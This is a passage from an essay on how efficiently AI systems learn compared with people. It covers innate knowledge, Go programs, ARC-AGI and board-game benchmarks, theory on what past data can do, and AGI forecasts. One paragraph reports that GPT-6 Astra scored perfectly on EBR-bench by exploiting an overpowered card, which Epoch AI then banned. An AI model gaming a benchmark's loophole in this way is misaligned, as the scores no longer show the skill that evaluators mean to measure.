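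The calculation shows that evolution cannot have given people anything like the parameters of a trained language model, or a large library of facts. But the stronger argument is mistaken, because a short piece of knowledge can have a large effect. Telling the estate agent that the rule was a list of requirements joined by "and" took only a few words and saved more than a million bits of learning. Sixty megabytes could hold a great many restrictions of that kind.

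Comparing the genome with a trained model is also misleading, because a trained model contains what it has learned. The genome is closer to the code that defines and trains a network. If that code has 5,000 lines of 50 bytes each, it takes up 250 kilobytes, and the preserved part of the genome is 240 times larger. By this comparison, people could start life with far more built-in knowledge than today's models.

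### Wiring rules and reward signals

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, believes animals inherit a great deal of knowledge. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Since the genome has no room for a full wiring diagram of the brain, it must contain rules for wiring, which can be very short. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador thinks this limited space may help, because it favours general rules over ones that suit only particular circumstances.

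In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate the large network's connections. The small network received labels for two of the large network's neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on digits, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and restarted the large one from the reproduced connections.

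A short description of a network can encode a good deal of its skill. A genome of about 2,000 parameters, 322 times smaller than the network it described, produced a network that recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. On small colour photographs, a harder task, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

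The inherited skill helped less with learning. On the photographs, the compressed network started ahead of an ordinary one but then improved at the same pace. A network that inherited knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that inherited nothing. The results were better when a network inherited only some of the layers trained on the photographs and learned the rest from pictures of house numbers. Inheriting the first two layers, which detect simple visual features, helped more when they came through the compressed genome than when they were copied directly. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. This supports Zador's view that general knowledge is the kind worth inheriting, though only for simple image tasks.

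Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks that evolution mainly supplied the signals that tell a brain what to learn. His essay in Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, builds on Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has two parts. In this theory, the "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing useful, while the "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reflexes and rewards. A young songbird, for example, learns its song by remembering an older bird's song and practising thousands of times, while some of its nerve cells respond to how closely each note matches the remembered one.

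Reward signals of this kind would fit easily into a genome. Patel compares them to lines of computer code and suggests that a thousand lines might be enough. They can also apply to things our ancestors never encountered. In Byrnes's theory, a baby instinctively flinches when something small and dark scuttles towards it. Other circuits learn to predict the flinch using anything the brain has learned since, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger it. Evolution had to provide only the flinch and the ability to learn what precedes it.

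The evidence for the theory is indirect. A 2023 *Nature* study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that most of the inherited detail is in those regions, but they also control breathing, temperature and hunger, which might need many cell types anyway. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

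Some neuroscientists doubt that evolution discovered any neat principles for engineers to copy. They see evolution as a blind fitting process that keeps whatever works, much as training adjusts the parameters of a large network. They think the brain learns in a similar way within a lifetime, and that its 100 trillion adjustable connections and rich experience let it handle most new situations because these fall between situations it has already met. If they are right, brute-force training is a reasonable model of how minds arise. Their view also suggests counting data differently, since Zador points out that evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals.

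But evolution could pass on the results of that experience only through the genome, so people cannot have inherited a large stock of remembered cases. The fitting view explains familiar skills better than the first few minutes of a strange game, when a player has few similar cases to draw on. Whatever people inherit must be compact, but it may still be important, and a machine may need something similar to match human efficiency.

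### Go with and without human games

Engineers can give a program knowledge directly, and the board game Go is an unusually clear test of whether this helps in the long run. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to imitate strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then improved it through play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

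AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had also started by learning from human games, by 89 to 11.

Zero also had a better network design than the version that beat Lee, so the 100–0 result does not measure the effect of the human games alone. DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation had taught the human-trained network how people play, including their mistakes and blind spots.

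Zero's designers still built in the rules of Go, a method of searching through future moves, and the fact that a position is equivalent after the board is rotated or reflected. All of this is exactly true of Go, whereas human opinions about good moves are only mostly true. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to play just as well without being able to look up the rules during its search.

Removing human knowledge made the program stronger but did not make it learn from less data. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, and AlphaGo Zero played more than 50 times as many in its first three days. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and quickly. A program learning to look after patients could not replace human knowledge with simulated practice.

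### Writing common sense down

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to supply general knowledge by hand. Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that nobody can be in two cities at once. Staff wrote this knowledge as formal statements from which a program could draw conclusions. Lenat hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could read ordinary text and learn the rest itself.

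Over the following decades Cyc accumulated tens of millions of statements and found some commercial uses, but it never became the self-teaching system Lenat had hoped for. Everyday knowledge proved hard to write down because so much of it depends on context. "Vampires do not exist" is true in biology but false in *Dracula*, so Cyc's staff had to divide its knowledge into separate contexts, each with its own assumptions.

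Cyc also shows that the number of facts does not explain why human learning is efficient. If each of its 20 million statements takes 50 bytes, they add up to a billion bytes, more than the human genome. Children start with less information and soon understand everyday situations that Cyc could not. Lenat may have been right that knowledge speeds up learning, but Cyc had no learning method that could make good use of its facts.

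### The bitter lesson and the case for starting intelligent

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from cases like these that general methods that use growing computation have always proved most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper. At the recent growth rate of training compute, about 80 times as much is available at the end of a three-year project as at the start.

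Sutton gives the example of computer chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. Chollet argues instead that Deep Blue's engineers supplied the intelligence. Each is partly right. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with thousands of features that its builders had chosen with help from a grandmaster. Later programs such as AlphaZero support Sutton's point about the trend, since they learned to judge positions for themselves.

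In the essay, Sutton also rejects building in the kind of knowledge that EMPA uses. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. On this view, EMPA's language of objects and contacts is a dead end because someone would have to keep extending it to cover liquids, shadows, promises and everything else.

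Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who helped lead the EMPA study, takes the opposite view. In a talk reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he contrasted today's AI, which starts out "very dumb" and becomes very smart, with people, who are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that. Tenenbaum wants machines that begin with basic models of the world, learn by interacting with it, and acquire language later. An MIT group built a system along these lines for a competition on infant common sense. It inferred what a character wanted by finding which goals would make the character's actions sensible. Combining this method with a neural network, the system succeeded on 98% of the tests.

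The results so far do not show which view is right. The infant tests and EMPA's games are small worlds, while Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows. Jacob Andreas, a colleague of Tenenbaum's who also works on such models, says that building them is slow and laborious, as Sutton would predict. But Sutton's examples come mainly from fields where more computation could replace missing knowledge, either because a computer can search through the possibilities or because data is plentiful. They are weaker evidence about tasks where each new example is hard to obtain.

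### When built-in knowledge helps

Built-in knowledge helps most when examples are scarce, nobody can generate more, and the knowledge is true in every case the learner will meet. The symmetry of a Go board and the contact rule in EMPA's games both meet the last condition. In such cases the knowledge reduces the data required and excludes nothing the learner needs. It also takes little effort to build in, because someone has to state it only once.

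Built-in knowledge limits performance when it is only roughly true and the learner cannot revise it. The estate agent who considered only "and" rules could not get below a 25% error rate however many sales came in, and the players who trusted their idea of a princess never found the hidden rewards. People can usually recover from such mistakes, because once they have seen the rewards they will look for them next time. EMPA cannot recover when its language does not cover a game. Knowledge is therefore safer as a starting point than as a fixed limit, although it is still a disadvantage if the learner has to unlearn it first, as seems to have happened when the network that inherited knowledge of digits had to learn about clothing.

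Tsividis and colleagues expect that any system that learns new games as fast as people will benefit from ideas like EMPA's, but they leave open whether engineers must write them in or machines can learn them. More recent evidence favours learning. ARC Prize's newest test consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and GPT-6 Astra was usually more efficient at them than the median human tester. Astra's developers may have trained it on similar games, but it is a general-purpose model and did not need a hand-written language of objects and contacts to learn new ones efficiently.

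## Knowledge acquired in pretraining

GPT-6 Astra learned new games without a hand-written language of objects and contacts, but its developers had first trained it on an enormous amount of data. The strongest objection to treating data and background knowledge as rivals is that whatever a model learns in pretraining becomes background knowledge for every later task, so adding data also adds knowledge. The estate agent's program is a poor analogy for such a model because it knew only its own records.

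The objection is right by definition, but the double bind is about situations with few examples of their own. Pretraining avoids it only if what a model has learned carries over to tasks its training data did not cover.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A pretrained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", it can continue with "chien", the French word for dog.

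1. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. At the last token, its attention layers look up the earlier tokens that matter most, here the two finished pairs.
3. Other layers combine these with what the parameters store about the words. "Mer" and "pain" are French for "sea" and "bread", so the French for "dog" becomes a likely continuation.
4. The model gives "chien" a high probability and writes it.

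A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, and it keeps nothing when the session ends. It can do this because its training text contained phrase books, glossaries, tables and quizzes. To predict the next entry in a list, a model has to work out from the earlier entries what kind of list it is.

A rough calculation shows why one example can be enough. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the list contains French translations and a 99% probability that the paired words are unrelated. If the list contains translations, "mer" has a 90% probability of following "sea". If the words are unrelated and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the probability is 1 in 50,000. Seeing "mer" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of French by 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000, from 1 to 99 against to about 455 to 1 in favour.

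An English-French word pair in the prompt supplies about 15 bits of evidence, and identifying French among the alternatives takes fewer than seven. Networks may not do this calculation, but it shows how little the example needs to contribute. A learner with no prior knowledge would need about 15,600 bits to learn the French for 1,000 words, and it could not work out the word for "dog" from any number of other pairs. The examples in the prompt only identify something the model already knows, so a fair test of learning needs tasks that were not in the training data.

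### Adapting to a new puzzle in 70 seconds

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of this kind. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or letting blocks fall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer is correct only if every cell is right.

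Language models can attempt the puzzles by in-context learning. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, used light fine-tuning instead, which changes the parameters slightly through a short burst of training on the new task's own examples. They started with a blank network of 18 million parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained it on 400 practice puzzles. A computer program generated 1,000 extra pairs for each, which made about 400,000 pairs in all.
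2. For each new puzzle, they multiplied its two to four examples by flipping, rotating, recolouring, moving and enlarging them.
3. They trained the network on this material for about 70 seconds on one graphics chip.
4. The network answered the new grid in 510 randomly moved and enlarged versions, and its two most common answers became its two permitted guesses.

The network solved 54.5% of 400 puzzles it had never seen. When the researchers skipped the earlier training on other puzzles, it solved 26.4%. The new puzzles' examples were the same both times, so about half of the higher score came from that earlier training.

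Adapting the network to all the new puzzles at once gave it more data but scored about ten percentage points lower than adapting it to each puzzle separately. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer training overwrote some of what the network had learned from the practice puzzles.

Some of the network's knowledge also came from its design. The researchers added several assumptions about images one at a time:

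| Design | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The network reads the grid as a single line of cells | 26.8% |
| It also knows how cells lie in two dimensions | 43.0% |
| It reads blocks of four cells, which can mix colours | 45.4% |
| Training moves each grid around a larger frame | 48.3% |
| Training also enlarges each grid by random amounts | 54.5% |

Together, the visual priors therefore added 27.7 percentage points, but their separate contributions are less certain. Knowledge of two dimensions added 16.2 points when it was introduced first, but removing it from the finished system subtracted only 3.5, presumably because the other priors supplied much of the same information.

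With these priors, the small network beat GPT-5, which scored 44.0%, but not the language model Grok 4, which scored 66.7%. Combining the small network with a second type of network raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. Language models usually receive the grids as a line of text, which obscures that one cell lies directly below another, so the puzzles were hard for them partly because they lacked an assumption about space. This is good evidence that the right prior can replace a great deal of data, but the same prior would be useless for a puzzle about words.

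Other small systems solve some ARC puzzles without any pretraining on text. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to a network with 7 million parameters that solves about 45% of the puzzles. Another winner, CompressARC, trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data. It looks for the shortest description of each puzzle and solves 20% to 34% of them, which is a rough measure of what a general preference for simplicity can achieve without relevant experience.

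### ARC-AGI from puzzles to games

ARC Prize has replaced the test twice as AI systems improved:

| Version | Task | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles with a few examples | 60% on average, 98% for the best | 79.6% in late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | At least two testers solved every puzzle | 29.4% in late 2025, nearly solved by spring 2026 |
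| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Small games with no instructions | 100% | Below 1% at launch, later 99.9% |

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so the human result shows that each puzzle can be solved without training, but not that a typical person would solve it. The 79.6% and 29.4% scores come from a system built around Grok 4. In the 2025 competition, which attracted 1,455 teams, the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. The claim that ARC-AGI-2 was almost solved by 2026 comes from a blogger, ddxgz.

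In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for the level, so trying everything is almost worthless. Later levels count for more. Scores at first were tiny, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with 100% on the published games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can write a runnable model of each game's rules, test it against what happens, and plan with it.

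GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical person. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded each game in its own compact shorthand, listing the objects, the controls and the steps still to take. In a separate test where it could write programs, it wrote one to navigate a maze game, then added rules for combat, a model of the patrolling guards, and finally a check of its predictions against what it saw. EMPA, the program with built-in ideas about games, worked in much the same way, but people had designed its language.

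Astra used actions efficiently but cost more per game than human testers. Testers received $115 for a session of about nine games and $5 for each game they finished, so a finished game cost about $18. Astra's run cost $18,817, which is at least $139 a game, since the unpublished set is only part of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games.

The score also counts only what happens inside a game. Under Chollet's own measure of intelligence, Astra's pretraining and any practice on similar games would count against it. The result does show that a pretrained model can work out unfamiliar rules from about as much experience as a person needs, at least in small games where the same action always has the same effect.

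### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Learning a new job takes longer and is messier than learning an ARC-AGI-3 game. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models can improve at a complicated task, the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers, by repeating it. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning. The tested part takes an experienced person two to four hours.

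In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the game ten times. It can use the first eight playthroughs to learn, and its score is the better of the last two. The score is out of 21 objectives, which the model has to discover for itself. It gets the rulebook, a map and a way of looking up cards. Its parameters do not change, so it can carry lessons forward only in the notes it writes and in the summaries that replace the older part of a conversation that has grown too long. Thirteen people completed the same task through a similar text interface, for $30 an hour plus bonuses of up to 50% for high scores. The best human score is 21.

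Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in its first results, in July, that the scores of three leading models stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. The models were bad at basic tactics. Threats in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to threats, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about eight rounds, compared with 15 for an expert. The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst, yet every model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

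Within months this had changed. Epoch AI measured learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it had only two playthroughs in all. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Benjamin Ou, who works on the test, has since reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs.

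The comparison slightly favors people over the models. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured human learning as the gain from the first two playthroughs to the last two. People knew the early playthroughs would not count, which may have lowered their starting scores and inflated their gains.

High scores do not always reflect broad skill. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid most of the tactics the test was meant to measure.

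Another card game, Slay the Spire, shows how much practice pretraining can replace. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading language models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *Amber Eye*, by the anonymous developer 8e9f, describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing it. It won 90 of 100 games at a very high difficulty, but only after 13.8 million practice games, and it examined 262,000 positions before each move. People have written a great deal about this popular game, and the language models' knowledge of it made them competent without millions of practice games, though not as good as the specialized program.

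### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that adding a skill to a pretrained model is expensive. This suggests that pretraining does not make models into educated learners. Patel says that a pretrained model needs 100 teachers to learn a new programming language, while a person with a general education does not. For each skill, developers pay at least hundreds of experts to produce worked examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Firms that supply this data advertise for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic company filings, and consultants to write up market research. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year.

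Developers then use these tasks for reinforcement learning. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Someone who learned to tidy up Word files this way would need decades of courses and millions of exercises.

This is the best argument against the view that pretraining has solved the problem, because it takes the model's earlier data as given and concerns only the next skill. But Patel's figures are estimates of what companies do, which may be more than a model needs.

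### Cheap data and missing memory

Developers may use so much data because they can afford to, as the cost is spread over many users. They also want more skill than a course provides. Someone who has finished one course is still a beginner, but the model has to handle every customer's documents reliably from its first day. The number of experts developers hire therefore reflects the value of the skill and is not evidence of the minimum number of examples needed to teach it.

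That is plausible for office work but not for robots. Patel points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complicated, open-ended jobs. Such recordings are expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to use fewer. A better explanation for the robots' limited abilities is that their models have had little relevant pretraining, since text contains almost nothing about how hard to grip a cup.

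A second explanation is memory. A person who learns a firm's preferred layout on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, but a model that works it out in one session starts the next without it. Developers therefore have to train into a model's parameters many things that an employee would learn on the job.

The test results partly support this. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, for $26,098. When the software also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, it reached 99.9% for less money. The gap was wider at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with its reasoning kept. In EBR-bench, changing how soon the software summarised a conversation changed GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, about as much as several newer models gained from practice.

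Better memory would not have been enough for the models of mid-2026. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, which was in effect a perfect set of notes, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives and stayed far below expert level. A later guide with explicit steps helped more. An independent audit found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The models that now learn from practice also take better notes, so the improvement seems to come from the models' own abilities as well as from the tools around them.

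Neither explanation accounts for the thousands of attempts per task. Reinforcement learning needs that many because a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is predictable. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, each mark carries about 0.08 bits on average, so 1,000 attempts yield about 80 bits. A teacher can convey that much in a few sentences explaining what went wrong.

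Patel's argument therefore holds for training that changes the parameters, which is still inefficient even when the model already knows a great deal. It is much weaker for learning within a session, where the newest models can be about as efficient as people. Making what the model learns in a session permanent is a separate problem. One possible method is to have the model rewrite a lesson in many forms and train on the results, which would use more compute but no new examples.

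### How far past data can help

Some new tasks have more in common with a model's training data than others. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a theorem about this overlap for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. In principle, a computer can solve such a task without any knowledge by trying every possible answer. Learning only saves time, so they measure its value as a speed-up.

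Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a general program can solve problems by trying all possible methods, spending more time on those with short descriptions. This takes at most about 2^L times as long as the best specialised method, where L is the length of that method in bits. If L is 100, the factor is about 10^30, which is far too slow to be practical.

Experience helps by making the right method shorter to describe. Suppose that 90 of the 100 bits describe pieces that the learner already has from earlier tasks. Only 10 bits are left to search for, and the factor falls to 1,024. The theorem gives the largest possible speed-up from past data:

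log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Here h is the solution, D is the past data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits the data saves in the shortest description of the solution. Each shared bit halves the search time. If the data and the solution share no information, the speed-up factor is 1, however much data there is.

A related theorem shows that the complexity of the data's source limits the gain. A complicated source, such as human writing, can keep helping a learner for longer than a simple one, which would soon stop helping even if it supplied a trillion tokens. This complicates the usual preference for simplicity, because a simple source is easier to learn but gives the learner less that it can use elsewhere.

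Achille and Soatto also estimate how the gain grows with the amount of training text. They assume that the structure shared by two long samples of text grows as a fixed power of their length, β, between 0 and 1. For a solution T tokens long and n tokens of training text, they get

log speed-up = T^β − β × T / n^(1−β).

If β = 0.5 and the solution is 10,000 tokens long, the logarithm of the speed-up is 50 with 10,000 tokens of training text, 95 with a million, and 99.5 with 100 million, and it can never exceed 100. On this assumption, more text of the same kind eventually adds almost nothing to the speed-up on a task of a given length, though longer tasks have more to gain.

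These are limits on an ideal learner, and a real model may fall well short of them. The shared information, like Solomonoff's method, cannot be calculated exactly. The theorem does not cover tasks where nobody can check the answer, and Achille and Soatto accept that most real problems involve some uncertainty of that kind.

Even so, the theorem helps to explain the uneven results. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have new rules, but the rules concern objects, obstacles and goals, which appear throughout a model's training data. A task can therefore look new to its designers but share most of its structure with the training data. A law firm's unwritten preferences about contracts have much less in common with public text. More public text would help a model understand contracts in general, but the model would still have to learn those preferences from the firm.

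## What the answer means for forecasts of general intelligence

A model that has to learn a law firm's unwritten preferences from the firm itself has few examples to learn from, and in most kinds of work people still learn better than models from so few examples. Forecasters largely agree on this but draw very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and what AI will be able to do before then.

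### Four forecasts from one gap

Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, thinks the gap in learning speed between humans and machines rules out AGI in the near future. Bouchard treats fast learning as part of general intelligence and sees no sign that machines are catching up quickly enough. Near-term AGI would then depend on using more data and compute to make up for slow learning, which Bouchard thinks cannot work. Bouchard first put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later the chance by the end of 2034 at under 1 in 5,000.

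Steven Byrnes also believes that today's methods lack something fundamental, but he expects someone to find it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls the missing piece a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is that people invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that the genome is too small to describe a complicated method. He expects this new kind of AI to reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, and thinks it is "probably 5–25 years" away. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take no more than 30 person-years of research.

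*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that deep learning is probably not missing anything fundamental. On this view, developers could close most of the gap with existing methods, such as world models, replaying past experience and synthetic data. These methods mostly use extra compute to save data, so AGI would be expensive but not far away.

Patel thinks larger models will not close the gap in data efficiency, but he argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI can automate common office work even if that gap remains. He leaves open whether AI could then solve the efficiency problem.

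### How long a discovery might take

Bouchard and Byrnes agree on the diagnosis and differ mainly over how long the missing idea will take to find. Bouchard makes the fair point that if it could turn up at any time, the past decade of progress in AI is no reason to expect it sooner.

A discovery can be unpredictable without being nearly impossible in the next nine years. If it is equally likely in every year, a 1 in 5,000 chance over nine years implies an average wait of about 45,000 years. If turning the idea into a working system took five of the nine years, the average wait would still have to be about 20,000 years. Modern AI research is about 70 years old, so nobody has evidence for waits that long.

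Byrnes's estimate of the compute has a different weakness. In a comment on the sample efficiency essay, Byrnes says he bases it mainly on how much computing the brain does, not on the data gap. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far fewer than its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming card. The brain proves that an efficient learner is possible, but not that such a learner would need little compute on computer chips. The sample efficiency essay's author expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer card offers.

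That author's forecast depends on how much compute the known methods need. At the recent growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, the largest training runs would reach 100 times today's compute in about three years and 1,000 times in about five. One commenter objects that the methods are known only in the sense that the ingredients of transformers were known 20 years before anyone combined them. The objection is good because world models have so far worked mainly in games and other narrow settings, and nobody has shown one broad enough to train a general language model.

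### Whether scale can make up for slow learning

Bouchard relies on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning for language models. Scaling it up again by the same factor as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. Doing so once more would take a trillion data centres, over 100 for every person alive.

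These figures show that developers cannot keep buying progress in this way for long. Progress could still continue, because the figures are based on methods staying the same, and better methods have been making models of a given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year.

Bouchard also argued in November 2025 that language models barely generalise, claiming as evidence that no model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Bouchard doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this.

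### Mathematics and other work with automatic checking

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

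Bouchard's claim about new ideas is therefore false, which matters for the forecast. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed.

The proof also bears on Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, which used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to explain how a simple core of intelligence could have escaped notice. Byrnes wrote that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, but that the proof might still turn out to be simple. Five days after Alpöge's release, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than a two-hundredth as long as the original. This fits his point that first solutions can be far more complicated than necessary. But the same essay predicts that language models will be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI, like the software libraries researchers already use, and a model that helped settle a 167-year-old problem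 is more than that.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes told Liron that he was somewhat surprised by how much language models can do. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau", since chess programs still improve at chess without becoming general. He still expected them to struggle more the less a task resembles anything on the internet or in the data that companies commission. The proofs are compatible with this, because their results are new but the definitions and techniques of number theory are covered in a huge published literature.

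In mathematics, the limits are compute and the supply of precisely stated problems. A model can make a thousand wrong attempts at a proof and lose only the compute, because a proof checker rejects them all. Slow learning therefore increases the compute needed in mathematics but does not limit what AI can achieve there.

### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

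This is roughly what Patel would expect, since developers can afford to train models on common tasks. But the rise in the index doesn't show whether models had more examples of such projects or became better at handling unfamiliar ones. Scores on types of project that no developer had trained for would distinguish these explanations.

The need for such examples had earlier led Patel to expect AGI slightly later, because a system that could learn as people do would not need them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) compares today's industry, which pays experts for worked examples, with the AI of the 1980s, when companies paid experts to write down their rules. Dependence on purchased examples may be a fair sign that machines still learn differently from people, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI can do paid work, because the index has risen more than 16-fold since it began.

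The essay on the sample efficiency gap argues that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than a model can adapt. Suppose a clerk learns to sort insurance claims from 50 examples and a model needs 5,000. A national insurer may receive 5,000 claims in a day, but a small local firm may not receive that many in ten years. If the national insurer changes its rules every month and retraining takes three months, it will still need clerks or a model that can work directly from the new rulebook.

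The limit for common, stable office work is how much of it the training data covers, which money can increase, while the limit for rare or changing work is how fast the system learns. Many jobs include both kinds of work. Patel thinks software engineering is one of them, and bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Liron, who has programmed since the age of ten, reports hardly looking at the code any more and telling an AI what to change. Both could be right, since companies may order much more software when it becomes cheap to write.

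### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Research depends on judgement, which is harder to check than a proof. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model plans the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in all. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

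Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which makes it fairly certain that the model was more efficient but leaves the size of its lead uncertain. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. An experiment is an example that takes a lot of computing to produce, so this test measures something close to sample efficiency, and a leading model has outperformed very skilled people on it.

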